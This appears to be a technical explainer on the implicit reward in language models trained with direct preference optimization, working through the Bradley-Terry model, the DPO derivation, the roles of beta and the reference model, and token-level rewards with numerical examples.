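# The implicit reward model in language models trained with direct preference optimization

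## Preference data, reward models and training against a reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to write responses that score well. DPO doesn't use a separate scoring model, but a language model trained with it still defines a score for any response, which is roughly how much more probable it makes that response than the model from which training started. This score is called the implicit reward because nobody trains a network to output it.

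### The probability of a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution (or takes the most probable one), appends it and runs the model again.

The same machinery works on text that the model did not write. One feeds in a prompt and a finished response, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token that actually comes next, and multiplies. For a few hundred tokens the product is tiny, so people add logarithms instead:

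$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The response then has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30, or about −4.6. No term in the sum is above zero, so long responses tend to have very low log-probabilities. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 300-token answer has a log-probability of −150. On its own, the log-probability is a poor guide to the quality of an answer. It is more useful to compare the log-probabilities that two models assign to the same response.

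The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the probabilities with which an agent chooses each action in a given state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's next-token distribution (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). One can also treat the whole response as a single action, in which case the policy is the distribution π(y | x) over complete responses. Calling a model a policy doesn't imply that it has goals. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, calls the pretrained model a "probabilistic policy" even before any reward is introduced.

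### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label marking which response is better. The better one is called the chosen response and the other is called the rejected response. The label can come from a person or from another language model.

Why ask for comparisons and not for grades? In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while synthetic tests suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. (Their labelers picked the best of four texts. Pairs are now the more common form.)

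But comparisons are noisy too. On four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, where random guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers on that project agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Rafailov and colleagues found that raters choosing between two summaries agreed with each other 65% of the time when both came from strong systems, and 87% of the time when one system was clearly worse.

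So a useful model of preferences has to output probabilities, and those probabilities should move away from one half as the gap in quality widens. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, does this in the simplest way available. It assumes that each response has a numerical reward $r$, and that the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

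where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. With equal rewards the probability is 0.5. A reward difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same labels as rewards of 101 and 100, so preference data cannot determine the zero point of the reward for a given prompt. The derivation of DPO depends on this ambiguity.

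The model also assumes that a single reward underlies all the labels. If 73% of annotators firmly preferred short answers and 27% firmly preferred long ones, the fitted rewards would be the same as if every annotator had the same mild preference for short answers and sometimes chose the long one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional DPO methods assume uniform preferences, and that the result often skews towards the majority of annotators.

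### Explicit reward models

An explicit reward model is a network that estimates these rewards. Developers usually start with a language model that already follows instructions and replace its last layer, which turns an internal vector into probabilities over the vocabulary, with a linear layer that has a single output. The network processes the prompt and the response as one sequence, and the new layer maps the vector at the final position to one number, the score. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and an internal vector of 1,280 numbers, so the new layer needs only about 1,280 weights. Training usually also adjusts the rest of the network.

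The training loss comes straight from the Bradley-Terry model. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ it is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The loss is 0.31 for a margin of 1, 0.69 for a margin of 0, and 1.31 for a margin of −1, where the model scores the rejected response higher. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The loss depends only on margins, so it doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the original language model.

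Xiao and Zhu note a slight mismatch between how a reward model learns and how people use it. It learns from pairs of responses, but it scores each response separately when the policy is later trained.

The amount of preference data needed depends heavily on the task. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to make a model's prose more cheerful or vividly descriptive. For summarization they used 60,000, and the result was more questionable.

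### RLHF and the KL penalty

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. These steps are now part of a longer process, in which most developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert sees preference training as mainly about style and qualities that are hard to quantify.

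In the last of the three steps, the policy starts as a copy of the instruction-following model. A second copy stays frozen and serves as the reference model. The policy then changes so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the responses that the policy writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β is a positive constant that sets how much each unit of distance costs.

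Written out, the KL divergence here is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy itself writes. The penalty therefore amounts to a deduction from the reward of each response, and Ziegler and colleagues apply it in that form:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a response a log-probability of −50 and training has raised it to −40. The log ratio is 10, so with β = 0.1 the deduction is 1 point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 1-point difference in reward corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response. With β = 1 the deduction would be 10 points, and very few responses would earn enough extra reward to offset it. In token-level implementations, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the deduction is applied at each token,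 while the reward model's score is usually added once, at the end of the response.

The main reason for the KL penalty is that the reward model is inaccurate on some text. It learned from responses that resemble the reference model's output, so its scores for very different text are less reliable, and reinforcement learning tends to find text that it scores too highly. Ziegler and colleagues warn that maximizing a sentiment classifier's output without a constraint would produce incoherent text. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In the experiments on style, the penalty also helped define the task, because the labelers judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

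A KL penalty does little about failures that come from the labels rather than from how the reward model extrapolates from them. For example, the summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, though not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

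β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, but it does not fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target distance.

### What DPO changed

The standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Xiao and Zhu count four networks in a PPO-based setup: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. The policy also has to generate new responses throughout training, which is slow and takes a lot of compute.

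Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective, which has an exact solution. They rearranged that solution to write the reward in terms of the policy and the reference model, which is where the implicit reward comes from. Substituting this expression for the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself.

Training then looks like ordinary supervised learning on a stored dataset. For each pair, the program computes the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under a frozen reference model. It adjusts the policy so that the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both. Training uses only these two networks and requires no sampling. This one supervised stage replaces two stages of RLHF, fitting a reward model and reinforcement learning. Somebody still has to collect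 the responses and labels beforehand, and DPO still normally follows fine-tuning on example answers.

In an early test of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the output with summaries written by people. When tokens were chosen without randomness, the setting at which PPO did best, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. The researchers did not test how DPO behaves in models with more than 6 billion parameters.

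Xiao and Zhu class DPO as an offline method, meaning that the policy learns from a fixed dataset and gets no feedback on new responses of its own. They suggest that PPO's exploration covers a wider range of situations and could help generalization.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open the question of how a DPO policy generalizes out of distribution, compared with learning from an explicit reward function. They had run one test, in which policies trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. When the policies always picked the most probable next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. With slightly random sampling, the figures were 31% and 23%. Rafailov and colleagues call this "initial evidence", which seems right, because the test covers a single change of domain and compares only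 the texts that the two policies wrote. We can't tell from those texts whether PPO did worse because its reward model generalized badly or because the reinforcement learning went badly.

A cleaner test would ignore the texts the policy writes and compare the implicit reward, used as a scorer, with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. This requires knowing exactly what the implicit reward is, including what the preference data leave undetermined. We can then measure how often it ranks the better response first on familiar and unfamiliar data. Because the same network defines the reward and writes the responses in DPO, we can also ask whether the reward describes what the policy pursues, a question that hardly comes up for a separate reward model. Being able to compute the reward doesn't show that the policy pursues it, since anyone can compute a log ratio from any two language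 models.

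## How a reward is read from a DPO-trained model

The RLHF objective increases when a policy's responses score well and decreases as the policy moves away from the reference model. For any reward, there is an exact formula for the policy that maximizes this objective. DPO inverts the formula, treating the trained policy as the maximizer and solving for the reward.

### From a reward to a policy

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the average of

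$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over responses that the policy π writes. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) - r(x,y)/\beta$. The next step folds the reward into the reference model. Multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and the two terms merge into the log of a single ratio. The multiplied numbers no longer add up to one, so we also need their sum:

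$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This sum is the partition function. Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

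Suppose only two responses to a prompt are possible, a plain one with a reward of 0 and a better one with a reward of 1, and β = 1. Then $Z(x)$ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.718 = 1.172, and the optimal policy looks like this:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | β log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0 | 0.768 | −0.16 |
| Better | 0.1 | 1 | 0.232 | 0.84 |

The better response becomes more likely, but the plain one stays more common because the reference model favors it heavily. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for the better response would be $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the optimal policy would produce it more than 99.9% of the time.

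Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, because it is a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Even estimating it takes a lot of compute, so the formula for π* is of little direct use for generating text.

### From a policy to a reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

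$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example with two responses, β log Z(x) is 0.16. Adding it to the last column of the table gives back the original rewards of 0 and 1.

The intractable $Z(x)$ is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

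$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Here π* is the optimal policy for whatever reward produced the labels, which nobody knows. DPO puts the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in its place (θ stands for the network's weights) and adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

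$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the loss of an explicit reward model, with $\hat r_\theta$ where the output of the linear layer used to be. The new term is the implicit reward, which is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

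Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) go through the same derivation in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, although they argue for training methods without an implicit reward. The disagreement is about what the algebra guarantees once real training begins, not about the algebra itself.

The loss takes a few lines of code, and the implementation that Rafailov and colleagues published also returns the implicit reward of every response, so one can monitor the rewards during training. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every implicit reward is 0 at first and every pair has a loss of 0.69.

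After training, the same formula scores any response, including text that neither model wrote. Take β = 0.1 and two responses to one prompt:

| | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | −42 | −50 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Response B | −38 | −36 | −2 | −0.2 |

The reward difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is σ(1.0), or 0.73. Yet the policy is about 55 times more likely to write B, since $e^4$ is about 55. This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much training changed the responses' probabilities relative to the reference model, not their final probabilities. The reference model made B more than a million times as probable as A, and training closed most of that gap. *SimPO* (2024), which proposes a method without a reference model, lists as one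 of DPO's drawbacks that a correct ranking by reward does not guarantee the same ranking by likelihood.

The policy would make A more probable than B only if the difference between their log ratios exceeded 14, which is the gap between their log probabilities under the reference model. At β = 0.1, that is a reward difference of 1.4, or a predicted 80% chance that A is preferred to B. A smaller β would require a smaller reward difference.

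### How training weights the pairs

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair, which tells the training program how to change the weights, is

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The term in square brackets gives the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The logistic factor in front sets the size of the update. It is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, and it grows towards 1 as the implicit reward of the rejected response rises above that of the chosen one.

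Suppose A and B are a training pair. If the label says that A is better, the implicit reward already agrees by a margin of 1, and the pair has a weight of 0.27. If the label says that B is better, the weight is 0.73. A pair that the implicit reward ranks correctly by a margin of 3 has a weight of only 0.05 and contributes little more to training. (The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues has the two rewards the wrong way round inside σ, which would give the most weight to pairs already ranked correctly. The version in their main text, given here, is right.)

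The weight also protects the model's language from degrading. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts were mostly the word "when" repeated. Log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted method can keep improving its objective by making rejected responses less probable, even if this damages the rest of the model's language. In DPO, the weight makes the updates small once the margin is wide.

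### One log-ratio reward for each set of equivalent rewards

Although the derivation dropped β log Z(x), Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log ratio can still express every reward that preference data could support, in the following sense.

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* puts two rewards in the same equivalence class if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because $f(x)$ cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which dividing by the partition function removes.

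Each class contains a reward of the log-ratio form. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class, with $Z(x)$ computed from that reward, gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The result is still in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. In the small example, this turned the rewards 0 and 1 into −0.16 and 0.84.

Each class also contains only one such reward. Suppose there were two, belonging to policies π and π′ and differing by $f(x)$. Then $\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response $y$. Summing over all responses gives $1 = e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so $f(x) = 0$ and the two rewards are the same. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 therefore fixes the offset, which the preference data leave undetermined.

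The proof needs a few assumptions:

- The reference model gives every response a probability above zero. (The usual output layer of a language model does this, though the probability may be absurdly small.)
- β is greater than zero.
- The policy can be any probability distribution over responses, whereas a real network can represent only some of them.

Connecting the reward to human preferences also requires the Bradley-Terry model, or the Plackett-Luce model, which extends it to rankings of more than two responses.

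"Only one" means one for a given reference model and a given β. If someone trains again with a different reference model and training works perfectly both times, the two policies will differ. Their implicit rewards will differ only by a function of the prompt, so the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt will be identical.

The theorem shows that a matching policy exists, but not that training finds it. Hu and colleagues reasonably object that the formula for π* solves an optimization problem without constraints, while in practice people stop training early or add weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero. These practices make the link between DPO and the RLHF objective less clear.

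Hu and colleagues also consider the common case of a dataset with two responses per prompt and a single label. In such data the chosen response wins 100% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model can match that only with an infinite margin. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and its minimizer does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. Trained models still resemble their reference models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to implicit constraints and subtle regularization effects. If they are right, the size of an implicit reward partly reflects how long and how fast the model trained. A predicted probability of 0.73 that A is preferred to B is then less trustworthy than the ranking of A above B.

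### Limits on comparing and scaling the reward

We can't use the implicit reward to compare responses to different prompts, because it omits β log Z(x), which is different for every prompt. Substituting the optimal policy π* into the RLHF objective gives exactly β log Z(x), so the omitted term is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on that prompt. Omitting it removes the information about which prompts allow good responses.

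A probability can't exceed 1, so the implicit reward of a response is at most −β log π_ref(y | x). If the reference model already gives a correct answer with a probability of 0.99, the implicit reward of that answer can't exceed about 0.001 at β = 0.1. For an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand attempts, the limit is about 0.69. A perfect answer to an easy question may therefore have a lower implicit reward than a mediocre answer to a hard one. An implicit reward of 0 means that the policy and the reference model give the response the same probability, not that the response is of average quality.

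Explicit reward models have the same gap, since their training never compares responses to different prompts either.

The scale of the reward also has to come from outside the weights. The weights of the two networks determine the log ratio, but they do not contain β, which is set before training. For A and B the log ratios are 8 and −2. With β = 0.1 the predicted preference for A is 0.73. With β = 0.5 it would be 0.99, and with β = 0.01 it would be 0.52. One cannot guess β from convention either, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summarization.

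Ranking two responses doesn't require β, because multiplying both rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, therefore compares the raw log ratios. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark, also leaves β out of its score. But calculating a probability from the rewards does require β. For example, *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how far changes such as typos lower the predicted preference for the better response, and for a DPO model the size of that drop depends on β.

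Changing β in the formula after training is different from training with another β. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2, on about 64,000 pairs with β values from 0.1 down to 0.005. They scored the models with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one of its own. Mistral scored 7.6 before DPO and 14.0 after training with β = 0.1. Its score peaked at 16.3 with β = 0.01 and fell to 12.4 with β = 0.005. Tulu 2 did best with β = 0.02, and its output was degenerate with β = 0.005.

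Over the same range of β, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs stayed between 72% and 78%. Even the Tulu 2 model with degenerate output ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. The choice of β therefore affected what the models wrote much more than how well their implicit rewards ranked other text.

Changing the reference model after training also changes the implicit reward, and can change which response ranks first. Suppose an evaluator uses a different reference model that gives A a log-probability of −44 and B one of −41. The rewards become 0.2 and 0.3, so B now ranks first, although the policy is unchanged. When Lambert and colleagues used a similar but different base model as the reference, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. A likely reason is that the probability of a long response differs more between two separately trained models than it does before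 and after DPO training, so the log ratio mostly measures how the two base models differ.

In principle, the remedy is to use the reference model from training, but Lambert and colleagues found that developers don't always say which model that was. The documentation for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models mentioned DPO but gave no further details. It isn't always safe to assume the obvious checkpoint, either. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable instruction-following model, so they made a reference model by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that using a stronger model as the reference helped only when it was similar to the model being trained.

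### Scoring without the reference model

Some evaluators do without a reference model when they can't get the right one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style, set $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to 1 for every response in that case. (Lack of memory is a weaker reason, since one can run the policy and the reference model one after the other.)

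No real model gives every response a probability of 1, but any other constant would produce the same ranking, so the evaluator in effect assumes a reference model that makes all responses equally probable. Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that training a policy on this assumption is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the objective includes a bonus for varied output instead of a penalty for diverging from the reference model. A DPO model was not trained that way, so this score is not its implicit reward.

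What changes is easy to see once we split up the new score:

$$\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \hat r_\theta(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The score is the implicit reward plus a term that is higher for text to which the reference model assigns a higher probability. For A and B, this term reverses the ranking, because −38 is higher than −42.

Liu, Liu and Cohan report the accuracy of both scores on the same held-out pairs, which shows how much the bonus affects accuracy. In the row for no DPO training, the policy is the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0 and accuracy is 50% by convention.

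| β in training | Mistral, implicit reward | Mistral, policy probability alone | Tulu 2, implicit reward | Tulu 2, policy probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Before DPO, both models gave the rejected response the higher probability for more than half of the pairs. At β = 0.1, which earlier projects had used with these models, ranking the pairs by the policy's probability alone was still no better than guessing, while the implicit reward ranked more than 70% of them correctly. With a smaller β, training moves the policy further from the reference model, so the log ratio contributes more to the policy's log probability and the two scores become more similar.

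Each extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so without a reference model the score favors short responses, as Lambert and colleagues point out. With the reference model, most of this effect cancels, because a long response has a low log-probability under both models. In the chat questions of *RM-Bench*, concise answers average 40 tokens and detailed plain-text answers average 351 to 406. If tokens averaged a log-probability of −0.5, a concise answer would score about −20 without the reference model and a detailed one roughly −190. A wrong word in the concise answer is unlikely to close that gap. *RM-Bench* pairs good and bad answers in every combination of styles, so a scorer that always picked the shorter answer would be right about half the time when the lengths differ.

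In *RewardBench*, Lambert and colleagues compared 14 DPO models with and without their reference models. Removing the reference model lowered the average score of all 14, by 4.5 to 18 points. Safety scores fell most, by 10 to 49 points, but reasoning scores rose for 11 of the models, in one case by nearly 14 points. The paper leaves the explanation to future work. One possible explanation is that many of the reasoning pairs contrast correct code with a version that differs by a token or two. Length hardly matters in such pairs, and a model that has read a lot of code may give the correct version a higher probability even before preference training.

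The three Qwen chat models also scored 25 to 36 points higher on ordinary chat questions when Lambert and colleagues removed the reference model. Qwen's documentation did not identify the reference model, so they may have been using the wrong one. If so, the gain is weak evidence for scoring without a reference and stronger evidence that a wrong reference harms scoring.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduces the length problem. If A has 100 tokens and B has 60, their averages are −0.42 and −0.63, and A ranks first again. *SimPO* uses this average, multiplied by a constant, as the reward during training, so it is the correct reward for a model trained that way, even without a reference model. For a DPO model, the average is a substitute that still includes the reference model's preferences among responses of equal length.

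## What the log ratio means for single tokens and partial responses

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens too:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If a response has 100 tokens and an implicit reward of 0.8, its tokens contribute 0.008 each on average, though some contribute much more and others contribute negative amounts. If these contributions were grades for the tokens, one could train a model on judgments of whole responses and then use the contributions to find which line of a proof went wrong.

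*From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the policy is optimal, a token's contribution is its own reward plus the change in the reward expected from the rest of the response.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as a single action. Here each token is an action, and the state $s_t$ consists of the prompt and the tokens before it. Each token makes the text longer, so no state repeats and the possible responses form a tree.

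Each token receives a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, which in RLHF is usually zero for every token except the last. The value $V^*(s)$ of a state is the highest expected total of future rewards, minus KL penalties, that any policy can achieve from that state. A finished response has a value of zero. The value of the prompt alone is β log Z(x), the constant that cancels out of the DPO loss.

Choosing one token is then the same problem as choosing one response, except that the reward of the choice is now $r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The solution has the same form as before, with $e^{V^*(s_t)/\beta}$ as the partition function:

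$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, e^{\left(r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\right)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives the main result:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

In reinforcement learning, the right-hand side is called an advantage. It compares what a token leads to with what the state was already worth, so a token can have a positive advantage without earning any reward itself. (Formulas differ between papers. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the advantage as above, while Rafailov and colleagues also count the reference model's log-probability as part of an action's value.)

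When we add up the advantages of all the tokens, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the prompt is left:

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

This is the same expression for the whole response that the original derivation gives.

### An example with two tokens

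Suppose β = 1 and every response has two tokens. At each position, the reference model picks either of two tokens with probability one half. The first token is A or B, and all reward arrives at the end. The better continuation of A has a reward of ln 3, or about 1.10, and the other three responses have a reward of 0.

With β = 1, the value of a state is the log of the average of $e^{r}$ over the reference model's continuations. After A, the exponentiated rewards are 3 and 1, which average 2, so the value is ln 2, or about 0.69. After B, both are 1, so the value is 0. At the start, the average is 1.5, so the value is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

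The optimal policy picks A with probability 2/3, because the averages after A and B are 2 and 1. The log ratio of A is therefore ln((2/3)/(1/2)), or 0.29. After A, the policy picks the better continuation with probability 3/4, which gives that token a log ratio of ln 1.5, or 0.41.

| Response | Final reward | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the better continuation | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
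| A, then the worse continuation | 0 | 0.29 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| B, then either continuation | 0 | −0.41 | 0 | −0.41 |

The first sum is ln 3 − ln 1.5 (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). Token A gets 0.29 even though it has no reward of its own. The responses in the second and third rows have the same reward and the same sum, but different tokens lower their scores. In the one that starts with A, the second token lowers the score because A could have led to a higher reward. In the other, B lowers the score, and the second token gets 0 because the reward is the same whichever token follows B.

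### Reward shaping

People who design reinforcement learning tasks often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, for instance a small reward for moving closer to a goal. The danger is that the additions change which behavior is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this can't happen if every addition has the form

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where Φ, the potential, is a function of the state. An agent that gains by entering a state with a high potential loses the same amount when it leaves. This method is called potential-based reward shaping.

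The log ratio of an optimal policy is a shaped reward, with $V^*$ as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues show that the shaping also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, because the intermediate values of $V^*$ cancel within each response and the two responses in a pair share a prompt. They use this to extend the equivalence theorem from whole responses to single-token rewards.

The extension also increases the ambiguity. Comparisons of whole responses leave one number undetermined for each prompt when we assign rewards to whole responses, and one for each unfinished text when we assign them to tokens. Suppose that labelers in the example had rewarded token A itself with 0.69, then added 0.41 for the better continuation or deducted 0.69 for the worse one. The finished responses would have had the same total rewards as in the table, and no log ratio would have changed. So we can't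 tell from a contribution of 0.29 whether A was good in itself or only made a good continuation possible.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. The algebra therefore can't show that a DPO model's token scores reflect what labelers cared about, so showing this takes experiments.

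### Errors planted in summaries

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then computed each token's contribution in summaries that they had altered. The writer of one post had an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job, but the altered summary gave the salary as 250k and the job as a management position. The tokens for the wrong salary and the wrong position stood out, while the contributions of the other tokens hardly changed. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. In two more examples, "busted knee" stood out in the summary of a post about shin splints, and "iPhone" in the summary of a post about video cameras.

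The preference labels covered only whole summaries, so the model learned something about where the errors were without being told. But three examples shown as colored text are weak evidence, and such obvious errors are easier to spot than a flaw in an argument. Rafailov and colleagues call the results qualitative and ask for a larger study.

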